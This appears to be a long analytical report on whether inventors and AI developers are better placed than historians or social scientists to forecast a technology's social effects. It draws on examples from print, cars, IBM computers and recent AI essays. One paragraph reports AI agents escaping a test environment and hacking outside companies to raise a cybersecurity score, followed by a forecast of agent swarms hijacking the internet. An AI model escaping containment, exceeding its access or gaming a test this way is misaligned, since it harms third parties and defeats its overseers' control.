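# Are technology builders well placed to forecast their technology's social effects?

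## The question and the terms it needs

Journalists, investors and governments often ask the people who make a new technology what it will do to jobs, politics and belief. Inventors and company founders usually answer, and listeners give their answers weight because few others know the technology so well. A common objection is that knowing how a technology works does not qualify someone to predict its social effects. A writer using the name Ratios raised this objection in May 2023 in *Against Conflating Expertise*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Ratios based the argument on a comparison with printing, writing that a master press mechanic of Gutenberg's era would not have been the person best equipped to predict the impact of the printing press.

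Ratios responds to a debate between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who wanted fast development with few restrictions, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It argues that readers trust LeCun too much because of his technical honours, when building an AI system and working out its implications take different skills. It says the second task draws on the study of war, game theory, sociology, economics and law, so the best guide may be a polymath with no technical standing. Ratios also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, another AI researcher, who favours safety measures and possibly regulation. Hinton and LeCun have much the same technical understanding of AI but disagree about what to do with it, so something else probably divides them. This supports the argument a little, although historians also disagree with one another.

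The post had a small audience (GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, lists 13 points and four comments), but the first commenter found its weak point by asking whether there were cases other than the printing press in which outsiders with a broad view had predicted an invention's consequences better than its inventors. The reply was that every other important breakthrough was such a case, with the Internet and nuclear weapons as examples. The next comment was sceptical. The last comment was that game theory prepares a person to think about nuclear weapons better than physics does, and that the Victorian novelist Wilkie Collins came up with the first version of mutually assured destruction, the idea that weapons terrible enough would keep the peace. Collins may deserve credit for the idea, but he died in 1889, about half a century before the discovery of nuclear fission,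 so he was not competing with the physicists who built the bomb. Nobody in the exchange looked up what those physicists had predicted.

The request for cases matters because "best equipped" is a comparison. A press mechanic could have predicted the Reformation poorly and still done better than a bishop or a lawyer of the same decade. To settle the point, we need to know what both builders and others expected. In the case of print, some of them wrote down their expectations, and those records are better evidence than an imagined mechanic.

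### Builders, capabilities and social effects

In this report, a *builder* is a person who invents, engineers or directs the development of a technology. The term includes the founders and research staff of the firms that make it, and executives who do no technical work themselves. The usual alternative to a builder as forecaster is a *domain expert*, a specialist in the subject of the forecast, such as a labour economist for a forecast about jobs or a strategist for one about war. Some people are both builders and domain experts.

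Builders make two kinds of prediction, which listeners easily confuse. A *capability forecast* is about what a technology will be able to do and when, such as "Within ten years a motor car will cover 300 miles without a repair." A *social-effect forecast* is about what will change in work, politics, belief, culture or war because people use the technology, such as "Motor cars will empty the town centres." An engineer could be excellent at the first kind and very bad at the second.

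Several steps separate a capability from its social effects. For the car, the capability is an engine light and strong enough to drive a carriage. A firm then has to turn the engine into a product with a price and with controls that an ordinary person can manage. Adoption follows if households buy cars and start driving to places they used to reach on foot or by train. Finally, institutions respond. Cities write parking rules and widen streets, banks lend money for cars, developers build houses where no railway runs, and cinema owners open drive-ins. These responses make cars more useful or more necessary, which encourages further adoption. *Diffusion* is this spread of a technology through a society, including the changes in firms, habits and laws that its use requires.

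Science fiction writers noticed long ago that a technology's social effects are harder to predict than the technology itself. *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) traces the observation through three of them. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that in 1880 it was easy to predict an automobile and very hard to predict a traffic problem. Robert Heinlein added in 1966 that many people had foreseen the success of the horseless carriage, but he knew of no writer who had foreseen its effect on American courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois combined the two points, saying that most science fiction could predict the car and some could predict the drive-in theatre, but hardly any could predict how the drive-in would change teenagers' sexual behaviour. Predicting the car was itself harder than Asimov suggested. When the American Press Association asked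 74 prominent men and women in 1892 to describe life a century later, a few mentioned roads and one predicted that roads would improve, but none foresaw the future of the automobile.

A forecast can also go wrong about adoption, the step between what a technology can do and its social effects. *Prediction Problems*, a web page of failed predictions, includes a story that Mercedes-Benz estimated around 1900 that world demand for cars would never exceed one million, mainly because there were too few chauffeurs. The story is doubtful, since no firm had that name until the 1920s, but a builder could plausibly make the mistake it describes. The supposed forecasters knew what a car could do, but they assumed that owners would hire someone else to drive, so they underestimated demand.

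Uncertainty also grows with each step in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the capability, 80% sure of a good product if the capability arrives, 80% sure of wide adoption if the product is good, and 80% sure of a particular political response if adoption is wide. Each estimate after the first is a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what follows if a stated event happens. Her confidence in the whole sequence should be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so she is more likely to be wrong than right about it even if her confidence in each step is justified.

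### How to judge a forecast

A forecast needs a date and definite content before anyone can mark it right or wrong. "By 1930 more than half of American households will own a car" meets that standard, but "Cars will transform the city" does not, because it has no date and almost any change would satisfy it. In 1964 Asimov described the world of 2014, so Scientific American could later check his forecasts. He had expected a worldwide propaganda drive in favour of birth control, for instance, but opposition to contraception remained strong. The magazine's reviewer concluded that technologies nearly always arrive later than writers like Asimov imagine, and that many sensible developments never happen because of how people behave.

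The other requirement is to compare the forecast with what other people were saying at the time. A correct forecast deserves little credit if everyone agreed with it, and a wrong one may still have been closer to the truth than the rest.

When forecasters state probabilities, the comparison can be numerical. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A person who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts.

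Squaring the error keeps forecasters from improving their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. When Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could do well under earlier scoring systems by "playing the system" instead of reporting what they expected. Under his score, a forecaster who believes that rain has probability *p* and announces *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². The slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For example, a forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% expects a score of 0.16. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she expects 0.20, which is worse.

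Brier also showed what to compare a score with. He took ten real rain forecasts, for periods in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.095 on the scale used here, which is half the figure from Brier's original formula because that formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately. Someone who knew only that it rains on three days in ten, and so said 30% every time, would have scored 0.21. That three-in-ten figure is a *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. A low score alone proves little, since anyone can get one in a desert by forecasting no rain every day. The forecaster's skill is measured by the difference between the two scores.

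Inventors have seldom stated probabilities, and a society adopts a technology such as the printing press only once. Even a single stated probability is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions will be wrong one time in five. Modern forecasting tournaments address this by asking many people many questions with set dates. Historical predictions have to be examined individually, by checking whether each had a date, whether it was definite, and what other forecasters predicted.

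### Lists of famous wrong predictions

Most people meet the subject through lists of confident statements that turned out absurd. *Calibrated Forecasts*, a page on the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's mathematics site, is typical. It gives 24 quotations without references, including a Western Union memo of 1876 dismissing the telephone, Lord Kelvin on the impossibility of heavier-than-air flight, and Bill Gates on 640K of memory.

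We cannot tell from such a list how often forecasters are wrong, because the compiler looked only for failures. Forecasters who were right nine times in ten would still make 24 wrong predictions in every 240. The list is also weak evidence against builders, because many of the speakers did not help build the thing they judged. They include a Yale management professor, a newspaper's editorial writer and a record company that turned down the Beatles. Nearly all of them were talking about whether something would work or sell. The closest to a forecast of social effects is the remark that aeroplanes had no military value. It is attributed to Ferdinand Foch, a professor of strategy, so if genuine it counts against the domain expert rather than the builder.

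Many of the quotations are not genuine. In the most famous, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney of *USA Today*, who had written a biography of Watson, checked about half a dozen such sayings from the technology industry and found that only one was real. Maney doubted that Watson ever said the line about five computers, and the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Watson calls it "probably apocryphal". The wording and the name also vary between lists. *Prediction Problems* credits a "Thomas A. Watson" of IBM, which was the name of Alexander Graham Bell's assistant.

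When Shapiro, editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, looked for the quotation's origin in *Our Daily Bleg*, the earliest record he had was a 1981 book of misguided predictions. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had printed a version in 1965, but it dates the estimate to the early 1950s and applies it only to the American economy. That fits the explanation in the IBM archive's answers to common questions. On 28 April 1953 Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders about one model, the IBM 701, a scientific machine that rented for between $12,000 and $18,000 a month. IBM had taken the plans to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and had received 18. Over the years, his boast about beating a sales target seems to have been turned into a mistaken forecast about the future of computing.

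The same episode shows what is lost when a list of builders' forecasts leaves out everyone else's. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, *Business Week* recalled in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 had been that eight or ten giant "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone. Soon afterwards, James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd of IBM thought they could find customers for thirty machines of a single design, which became the 701. The 18 orders suggest that thirty was too many, but their forecast was much less wrong than the prevailing opinion, and lists of blunders leave out forecasts like theirs.

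None of this makes builders good forecasters. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM expected to sell 50 of its next machine, the 650, and made nearly 2,000. That was a far worse miss than expecting five orders for the 701 and getting 18. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read the published predictions about computers from the mid-1940s to 1964. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* reports their finding that experts failed to see the computer's potential only before 1950. Expectations then became wildly optimistic for most of the decade, and realistic from about 1958. Schnaars and Carvalho thought the Watson quotation had given a misleading picture of expert opinion. However, their study is mainly about the growth of a market, and someone can forecast computer sales correctly without foreseeing how computers will affect society.

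This report describes three views of how well placed builders are to forecast social effects: that they have the wrong expertise, that they see the effects first, and that nobody can foresee the effects. It then tests these views against print, the telephone, radio, aircraft, the atomic bomb, the computer and AI.

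## The view that builders know the machine and not the society

*Technological determinism* is the doctrine that a technology's own properties fix its social effects. If it were true, builders would be the obvious people to ask about those effects, and people who doubt builders' foresight usually begin by rejecting it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects it too. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because firms and governments had to work out how to use them. "Normal" here means that AI will affect society through the same slow human processes as earlier inventions, not that its effects will be minor. Most of those processes lie outside a computer scientist's training, so the essay also gives a reason to doubt builders' forecasts of social effects.

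### The stages after invention

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four things that people often lump together as AI progress. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce more text. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. The fourth is *diffusion*, which Narayanan's slide presentation of the same title divides into early adoption and later adaptation. The slides list separate obstacles and measurements for each stage, roughly as follows.

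| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable performance; fitting a general method to a real task | Trials of whether professionals work better with the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Time to learn; safety worries | Surveys |
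| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Builders can make mistakes as early as the second row. Epic, an American medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point a warning is of little use. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention "Sydney", an early version of the Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. A better engineer might have caught the sepsis error, which was technical. Sydney's developers misjudged how people would use a chatbot, which is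 closer to the kind of mistake that critics of builders have in mind.

Products that act in the real world also take time to improve. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, gave two reasons for the delay when she questioned Narayanan in their *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for a system to encounter situations in which it fails, and people may not want to be test subjects while it learns. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours of practice. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone.

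The electric factory is the best historical example of slow adaptation. Kapoor and Narayanan take it from the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. An engineer in 1885 could have known everything about dynamos without knowing any of this, because manufacturers learned it by trial and error over the following decades.

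Builders who rely on their own measurements can miss the later stages. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job does not consist of answering exam questions. Surveys of how many people use a tool can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but there will still be a gap between how many people have tried a tool and how much work they do with it.

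In a December 2024 essay with Benedikt Ströbl, Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to industry insiders about the future of technology, "especially its societal impacts". They thought access to unreleased models put insiders at most a few months ahead. They also argued that technical people become overconfident because they overrate technical factors. The progress of self-driving cars, for instance, depended partly on how much experimentation the public would tolerate on its roads. Their other reason was that insiders profit from optimistic forecasts. This is a separate objection, because even a builder who foresaw social effects perfectly could have a motive to mislead.

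Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who did better at predicting the technology than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a description of the world of 2026. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but said his predictions about its social impacts mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. He is only one forecaster, and his critics chose the example. Still, the same person made both sets of forecasts at the same time, so differences in intelligence or effort cannot explain the gap.

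### Technologies that reorganise people

Kapoor and Narayanan explain why social effects arrive late, but they say less about what those effects will be. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social scientists and statisticians, try to say more. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that a language model is more like a library, a market or a bureaucracy than an artificial person. Such institutions condense more information than anyone could handle into something usable. A price summarizes information about production and demand, and a census category summarizes millions of households. A language model also summarizes an enormous body of writing, so a job applicant who asks it for a cover letter is borrowing from thousands of earlier applicants.

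The comparison matters for forecasting because every summary leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. To trade grain nationally, merchants needed a few standard grades, so that a buyer could order wheat without inspecting it. The grades were crude, and the owners of grain elevators, the large buildings where grain was stored, learned to exploit them by buying poor grain cheaply and mixing in just enough good grain for the whole lot to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. Someone who understood only the machinery of a grain elevator would not have predicted this conflict, because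 it came from the grading rules and from who was in a position to use them.

### Recurring errors

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar argument to builders on 2 December 2025, in an invited talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The AI and Society Lab at Princeton's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) says nearly 10,000 people attended. In the talk's abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she says that a technology has revolutionary effects when it makes something people already want cheap, easy and large in scale. She thinks technologists tend to look at "outdated or ill-fitting benchmarks" instead.

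Her main example of a bad benchmark is the horse. According to a written summary by her research group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, most technologists in the early car industry thought of cars as replacements for horses. They judged cars by speed, and early defenders added that cars would leave less manure in the streets. Both points were true, but they had little to do with how cars eventually changed cities.

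A related error is to imagine one replacement at a time. A forecaster who pictures one car replacing one horse misses the effects that appear only when most people own a car. A few thousand cars would have made Manhattan cleaner and let their owners travel faster, but millions of cars let people move to the suburbs, where they had long commutes, and brought traffic jams and pollution.

*Invited talk*, Yin's notes on Tufekci's lecture, records another error, which is to assume that whoever holds power will control the new tool. According to Tufekci, the Catholic Church expected printing to give it more Bibles and indulgences, and in 2012 the Obama White House and Silicon Valley assumed that Democrats would always use social media better than their opponents.

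Forecasters also overlook the ways difficulty can be useful, which Tufekci's group calls "load-bearing frictions". A customised cover letter used to show that an applicant cared about the job, because it took an evening to write. Once a chatbot can write one in seconds, the letter no longer shows this, and Tufekci expects employers to fall back on personal networks and elite universities. A builder testing the chatbot would check whether it writes good letters, but predicting the change in hiring also requires knowing why employers wanted letters.

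The list is a useful set of questions to ask about a forecast, but it is weaker as evidence about builders. Like the lists of famous blunders, it leaves out the successes. Its printing press example also concerns a mistaken forecast by the Church, which did not invent the press and knew more about European religion than any printer did.

### The three-factor calculation

Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps, as in the earlier example with four steps at 80%, also shows how much a builder's knowledge is worth. For an effect that needs a capability, wide adoption and a particular response from institutions or the public, the product is

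P(effect) = P(capability) × P(adoption, given the capability) × P(response, given both).

A builder might forecast whether AI tutors will lead governments to close a third of their schools. She may be certain that the tutor will work, so her first factor is 1. If she has no idea whether families will use it or how governments will react, each of the other two factors could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Her forecast could then reasonably be as low as 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 or as high as 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so being right about the technology barely helps her predict the school closures.

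The same calculation also shows the limits of her critics' forecasts. An education specialist might know that adoption and the response each have a probability of 0.9, but not whether the tutor will work. If the first factor could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the specialist's forecast runs from 0.081 to 0.729, which is not much narrower than the builder's. If the two talked, they could put the answer at 0.81. A builder's advice is therefore most useful while the capability is still in doubt. Once a product is on sale and anyone can test it, outsiders can find out for themselves whether it works.

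An exception arises when adoption and the response are both very likely, because the builder's knowledge then nearly settles the matter. If each has a probability of 0.95, the probability of the effect is about 0.90 times that of the capability. The forecast is then about 0.90 if the machine works and zero if it does not, and the builder is the person most likely to know which. This can happen when a single determined user is enough to produce the effect. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They wrote in May 2026 that an attacker who wants to misuse AI does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, but they still treat the response as open because defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses. Even so, a builder who knows that a system can break into most computers knows a large part of what the forecast requires, and far more than a historian of technology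 who has not heard of the system.

### Objections from people who think AI is different

Critics of "normal technology" think the exception covers much more than this. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying in May 2026, agrees with them about jobs. He noted that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had looked vulnerable to automation. He disagrees about safety, because he expects AI to become dangerous quickly in areas such as hacking and biology, through emergent abilities that even the developers had not known about. If he is right about safety, builders' technical knowledge would matter more because capability would decide more of the outcome, but that knowledge would be incomplete.

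Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, makes a broader objection. In that scenario, AI systems speed up AI research until, within a few years, they far exceed human abilities. Alexander was surprised that Kapoor and Narayanan said so little about such self-improvement. They answered in their guide that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. The disagreement is about whether a sufficiently capable AI could do the work of adoption itself, for instance by redesigning a company's procedures or building the missing product. If it could, the second factor in the calculation would move towards 1 soon after the first did. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence does not rule out this possibility, because it comes from electricity and computers, which could not help anyone reorganise a factory in this way. But laws, public trust and the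 need to test medicines on people would remain as obstacles, because even a very capable AI could not settle them on everyone else's behalf.

Other critics object to the word "normal". oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She argues that people must face how different AI may be, and that work on governing it and making it safe is urgent. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman sympathises with the essay, but worries that the word implies that AI will behave in familiar, understandable ways. This is a fair criticism of the title, but it does little to show that builders are good forecasters, because if AI has no good precedent, nobody has practised predicting the effects of anything like it.

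### Whether historians and sociologists do better

There is good reason to think that builders lack something they would need to forecast social effects, but historians and sociologists may lack it too. None of the 74 prominent people whom the American Press Association consulted in 1892 foresaw the car, and a wide general education evidently did not help them.

Some of the strongest doubts come from social scientists. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that "what happens next" is not a question computer scientists can really answer, and that the social sciences "aren't anywhere near ready" to take it over. He and Shalizi later wrote that the consequences of AI are impossible to predict, though scholars can map them as they happen. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg similarly stressed how uncertain the uses of any invention are. Farrell,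 Gopnik and colleagues ask whether language models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. They find a respectable argument for each and know which mechanisms to examine, but they do not know which will prevail. The models are most accurate about common situations, which could push everyone towards the average, but the models could also help people combine perspectives that would otherwise never meet.

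Tufekci is similarly frank. *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) reports that, in a version of her talk given to radiologists the same week, she said people have a poor record of predicting the future and included herself. She does make some testable forecasts. According to Yin, she predicted that AI companies would turn to advertising, affiliate sales and product placement, because coding tools alone would not earn enough to justify the companies' valuations. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. She deserves only a little credit for that prediction, because the press had already reported that the company was considering advertisements.

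Narayanan favors domain experts, who he says on his slides know much more than AI researchers or economists about the power and limits of AI in their own work. This is plausible for the second and third rows of the table, where an experienced nurse could probably have said what a useful sepsis warning looks like. It is less convincing for the last row, because a nurse has no special insight into how AI will change hospital finance or the politics of health care.

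This debate began with a narrower claim. Ratios thought that Yuval Noah Harari, as a historian with a broad view, might be better placed than Yann LeCun to explore the implications of AI. We can test that only against the two men's predictions, and neither has made many that we can use.

In his best-known forecast on the subject, published in *The Atlantic* in 2018, Harari argued that AI could tip the balance from democracy towards dictatorship by making it easier to process information centrally and manipulate people. He gave no date or measure. Farrell and Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mention his claim as an example of speculation and give reasons why the effect might go the other way. Dictatorships suppress open dissent, so they have little data on what dissent looks like before it breaks out, and an AI system trained on that data may miss the next revolt.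 Chinese provincial officials already manipulate the economic statistics by which their superiors judge them. If the superiors start relying on reports written by language models, the officials can slant the documents that the models read. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that nobody really knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule. In the same article, Harari did give a date for another prediction, that a "useless class" of people without employable skills might emerge by 2050, but because he said only that it might, the prediction can't be proved wrong.

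LeCun's social forecasts are no easier to check. He told the BBC in June 2023 that AI would not put many people out of work permanently. Because he said "permanently", he can always answer that those who lose their jobs will find work later. He was more definite about capabilities. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a system trained only on text, even a distant "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 language models were answering such questions correctly. The clearest test of either man's forecasts therefore went against LeCun. But it tested a forecast about capabilities, which builders are supposed to be good at predicting, and Harari made no forecast on that question.

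LeCun's technical honours are therefore a poor reason to prefer his opinion about politics or jobs. Harari's learning might make him a better guide, but his published forecasts are not yet evidence that it has. A specialist in how officials in authoritarian states behave would be a more natural choice than either of them for the question about dictatorship.

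## The view that builders see the effects first

People who defend builders' foresight can accept most of what the critics say about slow adoption. They reply that somebody has to notice early that a technology will matter, and that the people making it usually notice first. Dario Amodei has argued this more fully than any other builder. He began his career as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and now heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes of AI developers a few years earlier, "We could see clearly where the exponential was going". Policymakers looked only at what AI could do at the time and saw something like a new consumer app.

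In the same passage, Amodei admits that the developers did not know what shape the effects would take, which made it hard to design good policies. He therefore claims to have foreseen the size of the change but not its form. Knowing the size alone is still useful. A printer who told a bishop in 1455 that the press would be the most important invention of the century would have given him a valuable warning, even without foreseeing Luther.

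Builders have four separate advantages to point to, and each has its own weakness.

### Early access

A lab works with a new model for weeks or months before the public can try it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says his sense of urgency comes partly from watching five years of progress "from within Anthropic" and seeing how the next few months of models are shaping up. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He says the public swings every few months between thinking AI has hit a wall and thinking a breakthrough has changed everything, while the underlying improvement stays smooth.

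Secrecy increases this advantage. Leo Szilard and the scientists behind the Franck Report could warn about atomic weapons in 1945 because almost nobody else knew that a bomb was coming. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), describes a smaller example. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards intended to protect privacy for decades. Until then, outsiders could not have based any forecast on the discovery. But outside experts explained what it meant, noting that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Cryptographers were still alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

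The usual objection is that builders get early access to a capability, and the value of that access depends on how quickly the social effect follows. Suppose a lab knows about a model six months before release. If the main effect on employment comes five years after release, the lab is forecasting five and a half years ahead and everyone else five, so the head start hardly matters. But if criminals can use the model to break into hospital computer systems in the first week after release, those six months are nearly all the warning time available.

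Amodei's most alarming recent forecast concerns an effect that would come quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped from a locked testing environment. They reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack could happen before the technology is widely adopted, so people who know what the agents can do can forecast much of it, though not how well others will defend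 their computers.

Labs also use their own products before anyone else, so they experience some effects on work early. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the company could be a "leading indicator" for the economy. By August 2026 its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgment more than technical knowledge. The paper also found that human attention was scarce, which no benchmark would have revealed. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff had started building tools to keep track of the agents.

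This is better evidence about society than a test score, because it concerns an organisation that has already adapted. But Anthropic is an unusual employer, because its staff chose to work on AI and much of what they produce is software, which AI writes well. An owner who had arranged a whole factory around electric motors in 1885 and generalised from it would have been largely right about the factories of the 1920s but badly wrong about those of 1890.

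### Which limits are temporary

Outsiders often base their forecasts on a technology's current faults. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and Amodei recalls that many people thought such weaknesses were inherent. He says they usually disappear because developers work on them directly. A company measures what its model does badly before each release, and customers report more faults afterward. The developers then collect tasks that expose these faults and train the next model on them, often fixing the problem within a few months. It would therefore have been bad advice to tell illustrators that their jobs were safe because image generators got fingers wrong.

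However, builders do not always know which limits will last, as LeCun's mistaken forecast about text-only systems showed. Builders also disagree with each other, so someone who trusts them still has to choose between LeCun and Amodei.

Amodei also claims that "people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a neat theory can turn out wrong. He is criticising the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In practice, he says, models have turned out to be psychologically messier, with a range of humanlike personas learned from human writing. This is a fair complaint against confident theorists. But he also says that the way models generalise from their training has repeatedly proved mysterious and unpredictable. This has been true for builders too, so their experience is a reason to doubt other people's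 certainty but helps them much less in making their own forecasts.

Other limits lie outside the model. Amodei's October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists several things that could hold back even a system cleverer than any Nobel laureate: cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data do not exist yet, and the law requires clinical trials. Developers can fix the fingers in generated images by gathering thousands of pictures of hands, but more examples will not make a ten-year trial finish in two. Amodei expects AI to find ways round many of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, but this is a forecast about biology and its regulators as much as about AI.

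He has some standing on biology, having worked in the field. He calls himself "an informed amateur" on economic development and suggests that a group of domain experts should write a better version of his essay, which is most of what critics of builders would ask for. His best-known forecast of a social effect, made in 2025, is that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He says he chose such a wide range because some firms will take years to adopt AI. He also expects start-ups to shorten the delay, either by helping old firms to use AI or by putting them out of business. He draws on his expertise when he forecasts what the models will do, but an economist would know at least as much about how start-ups will affect old firms.

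### Usage data

Companies that sell AI can see what their customers do with it. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations every day and used automatic classifiers to label the purpose and product of each. It also linked the records, under privacy protections, to a survey of about 9,700 users, drawing up to 20 sessions per respondent from a few weeks in May and June.

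Anthropic can see how much work people delegate to Claude. Someone who writes a blog post with Claude in an ordinary chat typically goes through 13 rounds of discussion, but the typical session in Claude Code, a product that works more independently, contains a single human instruction. The survey also found that people who hand over whole tasks are more optimistic than other users about AI's effect on their pay and job security. Anthropic's researchers cannot rule out that people who were already enthusiastic about AI delegate more. Still, a sociologist without the company's records would find it hard to connect what people believe about AI with how they use it.

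OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming used a similar design in *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025. Automatic classifiers sorted about a million conversations so that no person had to read them. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70% in about a year. Anyone who thought of the chatbot mainly as an office tool would have looked for its social effects in the wrong place, and OpenAI was in a position to know this first.

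Usage data describes only users, but a technology also affects people who never use it. Only 12% of Anthropic's respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of American employment. Even a perfectly representative sample of users would omit a graduate who applies for a job that a firm has decided not to fill.

Anthropic had to ask employers about their hiring decisions because a job that nobody advertises doesn't show up in a chat log. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Interviews with customers are an improvement on chat logs, but they miss firms that avoid AI and firms that have closed because of it. Amodei wants governments to track job displacement because they have types of data that his company lacks.

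Usage data also describes the present, so forecasting from it requires a model. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which opens with the sentence "We don't know yet how AI will reshape the economy," offers one for the American economy of 2030. Readers enter their own expectations of how capable AI will be and how widely firms will use it. In the model, if growth rises to no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than anything in economic history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. These forecasts are conditional. A builder's special knowledge helps mainly with estimating how capable AI will be, and even the economists at Amodei's own company leave the choice of scenario to the reader.

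### Forecasts that are also plans

Unlike other forecasters, builders can help their predictions come true, because they set a product's price, choose its safeguards and decide when to release it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and by the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He had earlier applied the point to jobs. A client can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, and he thought AI companies had some room to steer clients towards the second.

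Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for his theory of how one company's choices can spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits have mentioned a practice, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in it.

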